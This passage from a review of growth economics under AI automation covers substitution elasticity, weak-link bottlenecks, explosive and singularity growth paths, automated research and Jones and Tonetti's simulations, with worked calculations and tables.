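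Jones describes a chain of 20 links in which making 17 infinitely strong can have modest effects. At σ = 0.3, output would rise to 2.3 times its original level if no workers moved between tasks (own calculation). The damage from breaking a single link could far exceed the benefit of strengthening 17, so Jones thinks weak links may speed up the risks from AI even as they delay the benefits. His example is a hacker who uses a powerful AI to attack the financial system.

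Zeira's later model, in *Machines as Engines of Growth* (2005), has a continuous range of tasks, ordered by how much capital it takes to replace a worker. Machine costs rise without limit towards the end of the range, and he gives chief executives and engineers as examples of jobs that are very hard to replace. At any wage, people are cheaper than machines for some tasks, so firms never stop employing them. Growth can still continue for ever with constant technology if the economy is productive enough and the average of the logarithm of machine costs is finite.

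The most expensive tasks matter little because they take up so little of the range. Suppose the machine for a task at position i costs 1/(1−i), so that it costs 1 at the start of the range, 10 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.999. An economy that used only machines would still produce 37% as much as it would if every machine cost 1 (own calculation). People keep their jobs forever in this model, even though the economy could still produce without them. If the chief executive's work were instead one of 100 tasks, and no machine could do it at any price, output without people would be zero.

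Real production seems closer to a finite list of tasks, since a chip factory has a fixed number of steps and cannot skip any. But the length of the list depends on what counts as one task. "Maintaining the machines" could be a single task that people still do, or thousands of different repairs, nearly all of which machines can do. The continuous version is reasonable if the factory can run without the remaining repairs, but badly misleading if one of them is to a pump that everything else depends on.

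### Fitting σ to the past

Economists have to estimate σ from economies in which people still do much of the work, and they can learn little about the extremes from ordinary changes in such economies. If nine of the bakery's ten tasks grow by 10%, output rises by 8.9% at σ = 0.5 and by 9.0% at both σ = 1 and σ = 2. The tenth task's share of costs differs more. It starts at 10% and would rise to 10.9% at σ = 0.5, stay the same at σ = 1 and fall to 9.6% at σ = 2 (own calculations). Economists therefore infer σ largely from prices and shares of income, but even these differences are small enough for other changes in the economy to obscure them.

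Near complete automation, small differences in σ change output enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the US economy, taken from Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke. If σ had the same range, infinitely productive machines in 95% of tasks would multiply output by between about 230 and 10 billion, with workers free to move to the remaining tasks (own calculation). Erdil and Besiroglu warn that predicting explosive growth means using economic models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

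Jones and Tonetti's data offer a check on σ for the past. By their estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the model, concentrating workers on fewer tasks should by itself have raised labour productivity by 1.7% divided by 1 − σ, which is 2.4% a year at σ = 0.3 and 5.7% at σ = 0.7. The actual increase was about 2.3% a year, so at σ = 0.3 other sources of productivity growth contributed roughly nothing, which is just about believable. It is not believable that σ was 0.7, because those other sources would then have had to lower productivity by about 3% a year for more than seventy years (own calculation).

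This argument for a low σ is only as reliable as its measure of automation, which comes from a language model's labels. If automation proceeded at half the estimated pace, a σ of about 0.65 would fit as well as 0.3 does now (own calculation).

A σ that fits the past well could still be wrong for the last tasks, because firms probably start with the tasks that are easiest to replace. Suppose vending machines can handle most of the bakery's sales, and the rest are wedding cakes, which nobody will order without talking to someone. An economist who watched the change would conclude that serving customers is easy to replace, even though σ for the wedding cakes could be close to zero. Such cases have little effect on an average over the whole economy until they are nearly all that is left.

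Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that some of the quantities Jones and Tonetti fit to past decades may change as AI improves. He also expects inventors to focus on the tasks that hold production back, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks together. This focus could remove weak links sooner even if σ stayed the same.

The evidence on substitution is even thinner for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily computing power and researchers' thinking replace each other at leading AI companies. It fits two versions of the production function to data from only four companies between 2014 and 2024.

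## Complete automation of research and explosive growth

The growth models described so far hold technology (A) constant or let it improve at a fixed rate. But technology comes from research, and machines can take over research tasks too. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers already help economists find papers, analyse data and solve equations. Automating research creates a feedback loop in which better technology lets the economy build more machines, which can then improve technology further.

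### Unbounded growth and infinite output

In a Type I explosion, like that of a fully automated economy with steadily improving technology, growth keeps accelerating but output is always finite. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. People writing about AI use the word for both types. Aghion and colleagues think Vernor Vinge predicted a Type II explosion, while Ray Kurzweil seems to expect Type I.

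The table compares yearly growth rates on three paths that all start at 2% (own calculation). In the Type I column, the growth rate itself rises by 2% a year.

| Year | Steady growth | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| 90 | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| 99 | 2% | 14% | 200% |
| 100 | 2% | 15% | infinite |

For the first fifty years, Type II growth is slower than Type I growth, and nobody could tell from the growth rate alone which path the economy was on.

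### When machines do all the research

The Type II column comes from a simplified version of Aghion and colleagues' Example 2, in which machines do every research task. New ideas then arrive at the rate

dA/dt = K·A^φ

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Past discoveries make the search easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative.

To find the date of the singularity, suppose that the stock of machines simply keeps pace with technology, so that A can stand in for K:

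dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

The growth rate of A is then A^φ, which rises as A rises if φ is positive. The equation also implies that A^(−φ) falls by exactly φ each year, so

A(t) = (A₀^(−φ) − φt)^(−1/φ)

The bracket reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at t = 1/(φ·A₀^φ), where A₀^φ is the starting growth rate. With φ at 0.5 and a starting rate of 2%, this singularity comes after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. With φ at 0.1 and the same starting rate, it comes after 500 years (own calculations).

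The first doubling takes 29 years and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before (own calculation), so infinitely many fit into those 100 years.

The full model, in which machines are built from saved output, behaves the same way. Aghion and colleagues multiply the growth rate of ideas by the growth rate of machines and, ignoring depreciation and a constant, get A^φ. They also show that ideas eventually grow faster than machines, so the growth rate of ideas must eventually exceed A^(φ/2). This is enough for a singularity whenever φ is positive.

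If people must do some of the research tasks and σ is below 1, research effort instead has a ceiling, just as output does when people must make some of the goods. At σ = 0.5, with machines doing 99% of research tasks, the ceiling is 10,000 times what the same researchers could do without machines. Growth still fades. With φ at 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, technology must be growing by less than 2% a year a century after research effort reaches its ceiling, however high the ceiling is (own calculation). Complete automation of research can turn this fading growth into a singularity, so it causes a bigger jump than complete automation of production.

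An economy can have explosive growth and still depend entirely on people. In Example 2, people still make all the goods, and output is A·L. If people left, output would be zero, and the machines would continue research only until they wore out.

### When machines do only part of the work

Example 3 produces a singularity without complete automation of anything. It assumes σ = 1, as in Zeira's model, for both goods and research. Let β₁ be the automation share in goods production and β₂ the automation share in research. With fixed numbers of workers and researchers, output is proportional to A·K^β₁ and new ideas arrive in proportion to K^β₂·A^φ. A singularity occurs if

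β₂ / [(1−β₁)(1−φ)] > 1

The left side measures the strength of the loop. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the stock of machines by 1/(1−β₁)%, and a 1% increase in machines eventually improves technology by β₂/(1−φ)%. If the product of these two numbers is above 1, each round of the loop produces a larger percentage increase than the last.

Suppose machines do half the tasks in both goods production and research, and φ is a half. A 1% improvement in technology then leads to 2% more machines, which lead to a further 2% improvement in technology. The left side is 2, so the economy reaches a singularity while people still do half the tasks.

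Aghion and colleagues stated the right condition but made a mistake in the last step of their proof. Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) published a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. It uses K^(1−β₁) and A^(1−φ) instead of K and A. If capital doesn't wear out, the growth of each quantity depends only on the size of the other. Combining the two equations gives one of the same form as dA/dt = A^(1+φ), with a positive exponent in place of φ exactly when the condition holds.

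Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is above 1 in research, growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without further automation, because researchers are no longer necessary.

### Ideas that get harder to find

All these results depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with a ratio, r, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%, r is one third. In Example 2, r equals 1/(1−φ), so r is above 1 when φ is positive.

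Using an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that r is about one third for the whole economy, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would not even keep growth steady with a constant population. Suppose automation suddenly raised technological growth to 20% a year. If r is one third and researchers never duplicate one another's work, growth would fall below 0.5% a century later. Technology would have improved 6.4-fold by then, slightly less than with steady 2% growth (own calculation).

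An r of one third also makes Example 3 much more demanding. The condition becomes

r·β₂ > 1 − β₁

so machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both goods and research (own calculation from Trammell and Korinek's version of the condition). At σ = 1, β₁ equals capital's share of income, which is about 42% in Jones and Tonetti's data. With that share, even complete automation of research would not cause a singularity.

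AI may be better at research than people have been. Ideas are hard to find partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and Aghion and colleagues note that an AI could absorb far more of what is already known. But if the easy discoveries have run out, AI will find new ones harder to make too. Trammell and Korinek add that average ability falls as more people become researchers, while developers can copy the best AI model as often as they like. Correcting for the decline in average ability raises r to about three fifths, which is still too low for automated research to cause a singularity by itself.

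Some fields have a much higher r. Trammell and Korinek estimate r at about 5 for semiconductors, assuming the industry gained nothing from discoveries elsewhere, and above 1 for AI software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a value for software that corresponds to a φ of 0.39 in the one-variable equation. At that value, software quality would have to double about 8.5 times, a 360-fold improvement, before its growth rate rose tenfold.

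I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree, because the feedback from better AI to faster AI research can be too weak even when AI does all the research. They estimate the current strength of this feedback with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They put r at about 1, so progress speeds itself up only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which requires each point to raise it by about 15%. They estimate that each point actually raises it by 9%, so 4.5 points would increase research effort by a little under half (own calculation).

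That 9% is based on Anthropic staff's estimate that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this estimate very likely too high. But the 9% is an average over a period when the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average implies.

### Research that cannot go faster

Most of these models assume that, with enough researchers, technology could advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers worked on it, because they would have to test one improvement before designing the next.

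In Trammell's model, progress depends on either the amount of research effort or the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. If that technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but still faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but cannot make growth accelerate forever. Trammell still expects automation to cause an explosion, partly because copies of an AI are much easier to coordinate than people, but he says hardly anyone has studied how fast this technology improves.

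Competition could also hold research back, because a firm profits from an invention only until a better one replaces it. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. If the first step becomes instantaneous, inventions replace one another so quickly that firms stop paying people to do the second step because it is no longer worthwhile, and growth fades. This limit comes from firms' need for profit, so it would not stop a government, or an AI that wanted the technology for its own use.

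### Machines that do everything but improve unevenly

Machines that can do a task may not get much better at it. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved modestly and thermodynamics limits their efficiency.

The fully automated economy with A at 0.4 grows at 3% a year. If σ were 0.5 and its machines became infinitely productive at half of all tasks but never improved at the rest, growth would rise to 27% a year and stay there (own calculation). Such growth would transform the economy, but it is neither a Type I nor a Type II explosion.

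The same problem arises in Example 4, in which an AI improves its own intelligence until that intelligence becomes infinite. Aghion and colleagues think physical tasks are clearly essential to production, so infinite intelligence might directly add little to output. It could still cause an output explosion by speeding up research into physical technology. They assume that the speed of this research is proportional to intelligence raised to some positive power, and conclude that physical technology would then explode too.

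The power has to be large enough, which means at least φ if the machines and people in physical research stay the same. Suppose intelligence follows the Type II path in the table, with φ at 0.5, and the power is 0.25. Intelligence becomes infinite after a hundred years, but physical technology advances only twice as far in that century as it would have if intelligence had never improved (own calculation).

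Physical limits rule out a literal singularity. In an earlier version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek treat the Type II explosion as a path that growth might resemble until land or energy ran short. Output could still grow a great deal before then. If energy use rose in proportion to technology on the Type II path, it would exceed the total sunlight reaching the Earth only in the last two years before the singularity (own calculation).

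Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also reject a literal singularity. They list energy supply, cooling and the minimum size of chip components among the things that could slow AI down, though they think investment could overcome some of them. They expect output growth to rise towards the rate at which computing power has historically grown, which they put at 20% to 30% a year.

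### Automating production and automating research

The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's survey compares the effects of automating production, research or both. Automating production reliably speeds up growth a great deal, because machines can then build more machines. Automating research alone is more likely to raise long-run growth only moderately, but it could also make growth more explosive than automating production alone would.

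The table gives the main cases, assuming that the population is constant, σ is below 1, and people are still needed for any work that machines have not completely taken over.

| Fully automated | r | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production only, technology improving at a fixed rate | any | accelerates without limit (Type I) |
| Research only | below 1 | fades |
| Research only | 1 | steady |
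| Research only | above 1 | infinite output in finite time (Type II) |
| Both | any above 0 | infinite output in finite time (Type II) |
| Both, with an essential natural resource in fixed supply | below 1 | eventually fades |

The rows for research alone and for both without the natural resource follow from the condition r·β₂ > 1 − β₁, with any automation share below 1 counted as zero, because incomplete automation has no effect on whether growth explodes when σ is below 1. If only research is completely automated, growth explodes when r is above 1. If both are, r only has to be above zero, so growth explodes even if ideas get harder to find very quickly.

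In the last row, other inputs can only partly replace the natural resource. In the long run, output can then grow only as fast as people or machines find ways to use less of the resource per unit of output, and this growth keeps slowing if r is below 1. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first, because natural resources currently receive such a small share of total income.

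Automating research alone could also lead to automated production. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. Even if the virtual researchers' discoveries eventually slowed, they might first work out how to automate the remaining work.

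Explosive growth does not always require automating the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that reaches a singularity after fully automating software research and only 5% of tasks in other sectors. Complete automation does not always produce explosive growth either, because a scarce resource or slow research can prevent it. A fully automated economy without explosive growth could still produce without people, whereas in Examples 2 and 3 output heads towards infinity but would fall to zero if people left. Whether growth explodes is therefore poor evidence of whether an economy still needs people.

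## Growth on the way to complete automation

Most of the comparisons so far held the automation share fixed and let capital accumulate indefinitely. In a real economy, automation and capital rise together, and people would see only their combined effect. In most models of this process, they would notice no threshold at complete automation, because growth depends on how fast the human share of tasks is shrinking and little on whether it ever reaches zero.

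### Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks

Aghion and colleagues consider a case where firms automate the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year and technology does not otherwise improve. If the fraction is 1%, people still do 37% of their original tasks after a hundred years and 5% after three hundred, and their share approaches zero without ever reaching it.

Growth is still steady. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on output is proportional to 1/(1−β)², so each 1% fall in the human share of tasks raises the ceiling by about 2%. If that share falls by 1% a year, capital accumulates to keep up, and output ends up growing at 2% a year. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, where the ceiling also rises by 2% a year, capital's share of income starts at zero, climbs gradually and levels off at about one third. Workers still receive the other two thirds, even as they perform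 a shrinking share of tasks.

Two forces hold the shares in place. At σ = 0.5, capital's income divided by labour's income is

(β/(1−β))² · L/K

Automation raises the first factor, and accumulating machines lowers the second. As in Baumol's cost disease, spending shifts away from goods that become cheap, so industries that firms automated long ago, such as farming, keep shrinking as a share of the economy. Automated goods maintain their combined share only because firms keep automating new ones.

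The table shows what happens at other speeds of automation when β is already close to 1 (own calculation). As before, saving is 20%, wear is 5% and A = 1, and σ is 0.5.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 1% | 2% | 35% |
| 2% | 4% | 45% |
| 4% | 8% | 65% |
| 6% | 12% | 85% |
| 7.5% or more | 15% | 100% |
| All of them at once | 15% | 100% |

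Long-run growth is the lower of the rate at which automation raises the ceiling and the rate at which machines can multiply, which is 15% a year. Aghion and colleagues credit Pascual Restrepo with the result that sufficiently fast automation pushes capital's share to 100% and turns the model into an AK model. In this example, automation is fast enough if it takes over at least 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year. An economy that automates 8% of them each year therefore has the same long-run growth as a fully automated one, even though it never automates every task.

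So the jump in long-run growth appears only if automation stops permanently before it is complete. If automation continues, growth varies smoothly with the speed of automation. But output without people is zero in every row except the last, because people still have some tasks in all the others.

Aghion and colleagues consider it too extreme to assume that machines never improve. Once technology also advances, growth is usually no longer steady, and either the growth rate or capital's share tends to rise. In one of their simulations, technology improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years. The growth rate of output is then

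g + β × (growth rate of capital)

which rises as β rises. Growth accelerates for a century and a half while the division of income between workers and owners stays the same. Anyone who watched only that division would think that nothing was happening.

Another simulation by Aghion and colleagues alternates between thirty years of automation and thirty years without any. It can produce a period of slow growth and a high capital share, which they cautiously compare to recent US experience. Observers could easily mistake a pause in automation for a permanent limit.

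### How long an almost fully automated economy looks fully automated

If automation stops at some β below 1 while machines keep multiplying, people are at first plentiful relative to the few tasks that need them, and the economy behaves as if it were fully automated. Later, labour becomes the scarce input. A convenient date for the change is when labour and capital each receive half of all income, because the scarcity of labour then matters as much as that of capital.

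For any σ, the formula for relative incomes is

capital's income / labour's income = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^(−(1−σ)/σ)

Setting this to 1 gives the amount of capital at which labour starts to bind:

K/L = (β/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 and β = 0.99, K/L has to reach 99², or about 9,800. If capital and labour start out equal and capital grows at a rate g_K, compounded continuously, the wait is

ln(β/(1−β)) / [(1−σ) · g_K]

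The table gives this in years for capital growing at 20% a year (own calculation).

| β | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 22 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 33 | 46 | 77 |
| 0.999 | 49 | 69 | 115 |
| 0.9999 | 66 | 92 | 154 |

At σ = 0.5, each tenfold cut in the human share postpones the change by about 23 years. Slower growth postpones it much further. With capital growing at 5% a year, an economy with 99% of its tasks automated would look fully automated for about 184 years.

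The change is also gradual. At β = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, output grows at 90% of capital's rate after 35 years, 50% after 46 years, and 10% after 57 years (own calculation). In practice, capital growth would also slow, since people build capital from saved output.

Labour's share of income falls and then recovers in the meantime. If capital and labour start out equal and workers can do any task, workers initially receive half of all income. As machines multiply, the workers' share drops to 1% after 23 years. By then every worker is doing one of the remaining human tasks, so adding more machines makes workers relatively scarcer and raises their share, which returns to half in year 46 (own calculation). For the first two decades, workers would seem to be becoming irrelevant, although output without them would be zero throughout.

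The delay assumes that nothing else runs short before people do. After 46 years the economy would have 9,800 times as much capital. If energy use rose in proportion, it would need roughly as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth (own calculation from Trammell and Korinek's figure). An energy shortage might well slow growth first.

β is also unlikely to stay constant for decades. If firms automate 5% of the remaining tasks each year, the amount of capital at which labour becomes the binding constraint rises by 10% a year at σ = 0.5. Capital growing at 20% a year then takes about 92 years to reach that amount, instead of 46 with β constant. If firms automate 10% a year, capital never reaches it (own calculation).

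### How much automation has contributed to growth

The speed of automation therefore matters a lot, and Jones and Tonetti try to measure it. They use US data for private business from 1950 to 2023, for farming from 1950 to 2021, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. They aim to explain growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that additional machines and workers don't account for.

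They split it into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that improves all tasks alike. Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. For private business, the baseline is −0.1% a year, capital's share averages 0.35 and machines' lead is 3.6 percentage points. Together these give the observed growth of 1.2% a year. Nearly all of that growth comes from machines improving. In the computer industry, machines' lead is 9.5 points.

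Better machines would have achieved little without further automation, however. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at existing ones. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, and further improvements to the machines would hardly have mattered. Productivity growth since 1950 would have been at least 87% lower. Income shares in Aghion and colleagues' model depend on the same two opposing effects, with automation raising capital's share and the falling cost of automated tasks lowering it.

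The calculation depends on which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, these are the tasks that take the most labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as advanced mathematics, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

The result also depends heavily on the language model's labels. Halving the automation rate reduces machines' lead in private business from 3.6 points to 0.1 and makes it negative for software. The result is less sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would still have eliminated 57% of productivity growth.

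### Three futures

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their simulations. Firms spend part of their output on research. New ideas improve machines a great deal and people a little, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Each round increases output, some of which pays for further research.

In the model, tasks range from easiest to hardest for machines. New ideas improve machines at all tasks by the same percentage, so machines are always worse at the hardest ones. Jones and Tonetti choose the model's parameters to match the rise in the automation share and in capital's share of income since 1950. They keep σ at 0.3 and set population growth at 1% a year.

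Past automation is little guide to the last few tasks, so they simulate three possibilities. In the first, machines eventually do everything. In the second, people always keep 3% of tasks. In the third, their baseline, machines remain useless at the last task, and the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

They run each possibility with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of US private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

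If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The three futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Capital's share of income goes to 100% if machines do everything, falls to zero if people keep 3% of tasks, and stays at around 36% in the baseline.

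With the computer industry's numbers, growth is already 4.2% a year when the simulation starts in 2020, about twice the actual US rate. It passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks. Jones and Tonetti regard the two sets of numbers as extremes and expect the future to be a mix of the two.

The figures above come from a preliminary draft dated 29 March, and they differ in other versions. In Jones's slides from February 2026, continuing the historical pattern raised income in 2060 by 19% instead of 13%. In his May slides, the gain was 15%, and "Moore's Law everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, replaced the computer-industry case. The general pattern stayed the same. The latest version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research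 working paper on 23 November.

### An explosion while people still have work

In the baseline, machines never become able to do the last task, but growth can still explode because of a feedback loop like the one in Aghion and colleagues' third example.

When output rises by 1%, so does spending on research. With r at one third, this produces about a third of a percent more ideas. In this model, ideas improve machines, which leads to more output, more capital and more automation. With the numbers for private business, 1% more ideas eventually raises output by about 2.9%, so one full round of the loop turns a 1% rise in output into a further rise of 0.95%. With the computer industry's numbers, the further rise is 2.06%.

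Growth settles at a finite rate if the loop strength is below 1, but that rate can still be very high. At a loop strength of 0.95, with the population growing at 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to approach this rate. If the loop strength is above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time.

The unautomated tasks do not prevent this because their share shrinks faster as the economy grows faster. The ceiling on output, which rose at a fixed rate in the constant-fraction case, therefore rises faster as growth speeds up. With the computer industry's numbers, the human share falls by about 0.64% for every 1% rise in income per person, so it reaches zero only when output becomes infinite. If people started from the 19% of tasks they did in 2023, they would do about 4% once income was ten times as high and 0.2% once it was a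 thousand times as high (own calculation, from a formula that is accurate only when the human share is small).

Jones and Tonetti write in their introduction that growth explodes only when the last weak links are automated. In the baseline, the explosion and the last automation happen at the same instant, so people still have work at every date before then.

Output without people is also zero at every date before then, because machines in the baseline are extremely bad at the tasks near the end of the range. They can do every task except the last, and a single task has no weight in a continuous range. But halving the distance to the last task makes machines about 15 times less productive. Without people, the economy would have to put nearly all of its machines into a small share of the tasks and would still produce nothing. Output without people would be above zero if each halving reduced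 machines' productivity by a factor of less than about 2.7 (own calculations). Jones and Tonetti use 3.93 for the parameter that controls this decline. Their list of values gives 3.46, apparently because it swaps two entries, since only 3.93 reproduces their results.

The table brings the three futures together. The last row is an own calculation from their equations.

| | Machines eventually do everything | Human share shrinks towards zero | People always keep 3% |
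|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, historical pattern | eventually explodes | rises very slowly towards 19% a year | rises, then falls towards 0.5% a year |
| Growth, computer industry's pattern | infinite income before 2060 | infinite income before 2060 | income stays finite |
| Capital's share of income in the end, historical pattern | 100% | about 36% | 0% |
| Output without people | above zero from the start | zero at every date | zero |

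In the first future, machines can already do every task, however badly, so output without people would be tiny at first but above zero. Firms give the hardest tasks to people only because people are cheaper.

The three futures therefore differ from the first day in whether the economy needs people, but their growth rates are the same for 75 years. An observer could not use growth data from that period to determine which of the three economies they were living in.

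### A long tail of hard tasks

Growth accelerates much faster in Davidson's model than in Jones and Tonetti's, but Davidson's model also shows little sign of a threshold, since the 99% cap on automation described earlier hardly lowers peak growth. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* also reports results for lower caps. Double-digit growth lasts 47 years with a cap of 95%, 34 years with 90% and 10 years with 60%. Even with a cap of 40%, it lasts five years and peaks at 12%. With a cap of 20%, growth never exceeds 6%.

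A second set of simulations allows full automation but makes some tasks much harder than the rest. AI can do this "long tail" of tasks only after developers train systems with far more computing power. The table shows some of the results.

| Share of tasks in the tail | Extra computing power needed for all of it | Peak growth | Years from the start of double-digit growth to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
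| none | none | 109% | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 times | 59% | 6 |
| 10% | 1 billion times | 60% | 15 |
| 30% | 1 billion times | 35% | 24 |
| 50% | 1 billion times | 37% | 41 |

Once double-digit growth begins, it never ends in any of these simulations, even the one in which people keep some tasks for another 41 years. Growth sometimes peaks before automation is complete, most often when the tail is very hard but contains few tasks. In those cases, growth is already slowing when machines take over the last task, years after the peak.

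A long tail can appear even if no task is especially hard. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume that AI gets better at a task by learning from data, and that doing the task generates this data. Data about financial models, for example, does not help much with training a surgical robot. When σ is below 1, the economy cannot do without the tasks that AI is bad at, so people keep doing them and producing the data that AI needs to learn them. In the paper's words, labour "trains its own replacement", and in the long run machines do everything.

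The last tasks take a very long time to automate. With a fixed stock of capital, the human share falls as a power of time instead of by a constant fraction each year. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, people would do 10% of tasks after ten years, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. At σ = 0.5, growth from automation alone would then fade away even though automation never stopped: the ceiling on output would rise by 20% a year in year 10, 2% in year 100 and 0.2% in year 1,000 (own calculation).

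Machines can do the tasks in this tail, but people can do them more cheaply. If people disappeared, the economy would lose its cheapest way of doing these tasks but could put more machines on them, whereas a task that no machine can do would stop it completely. Counting the tasks that people still do doesn't show which ones machines could do and which they couldn't.

The slow ending also depends on holding the capital stock fixed. When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy build more machines, growth explodes in finite time. This happens even if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, additional data brings steeply diminishing returns, and capital wears out quickly. A richer economy does more of everything and so collects more data, which never wears out. The data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over more tasks.

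Automation may also spread unevenly. If data from one task helps with related tasks, a group of closely related industries can automate quickly while people still do most of the work everywhere else. For example, software might automate sooner than power stations and mines. Farboodi and colleagues show that even weak links between tasks are enough for machines to do everything eventually, but industries outside the fast group may take a long time to automate.

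### Objections to the slow path

Critics of Jones and Tonetti most often argue that a model fitted to past automation cannot describe AI. Coey points out that an economist could have built the same model ten years ago. His objections are easier to weigh once the loop strength is known, because the historical case is very close to the dividing line.

Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

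loop strength ≈ [0.5% + automation rate / (1−σ)] / 3%

Here 0.5% is the rate at which people improve and 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. At σ = 0.3, the loop strength exceeds 1 if firms automate more than 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year. The estimate from the language model's labels is 1.7%. With the same automation rate and σ at 0.5, the loop strength would be 1.3. With σ at 0.3 and half the automation rate, it would be about 0.57, and income per person would eventually grow by 1.3% a year (own calculations). The data are not enough to determine whether growth explodes if AI merely continues the historical pattern.

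This hardly matters for the next few generations, because a loop strength just above 1 leads to an explosion so far away that nobody alive today would see it. Even at a loop strength of 1.3, Jones and Tonetti's approximation puts the explosion about 170 years away, starting from growth of 2% a year (own calculation). For the computer-industry case, the same approximation gives 23 years, while the full simulation gives 40.

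Coey thinks AI could change how research works by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. In the model, this would raise φ, which Jones and Tonetti set at −2, a value at which past discoveries make new ones much harder to find. Raising φ to −1.8 would push the loop strength for private business above 1 if nothing else changed (own calculation). That increase is small compared with what AI optimists expect.

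The result also changes a lot if, as he argues, inventors would focus on the tasks that hold production back. Suppose they improved machines enough at hard tasks that halving the distance to the last task made machines 11 times less productive instead of 15 times. The loop strength for private business would then be about 1.1 (own calculation). Directed research might fail, though, if the last tasks are hard for reasons that more money cannot fix.

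Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI instead of with the human population. This seems a fairly small change, because the model already counts AI as capital, and capital can multiply. Digital workers would remove the bottleneck only if they could do the tasks that people still do, and the three futures leave open whether they could. But data centres may expand much faster than capital in general, and a model with a single stock of capital that grows by saving 20% of output cannot represent that.

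Another of his objections concerns tasks that people and machines do together. In the model, a better computer doesn't make a person more productive at a human task, though it may make their work more valuable. If better tools do help people with the tasks that hold production back, growth could be faster than Jones and Tonetti predict. But the economy would need people just as much, because those tasks would still require a person, such as a nurse who uses excellent software.

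*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of this literature, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with that of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But the two models differ mainly in how fast automation advances. Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case also reaches a singularity while people still have tasks, because automation there is fast enough.

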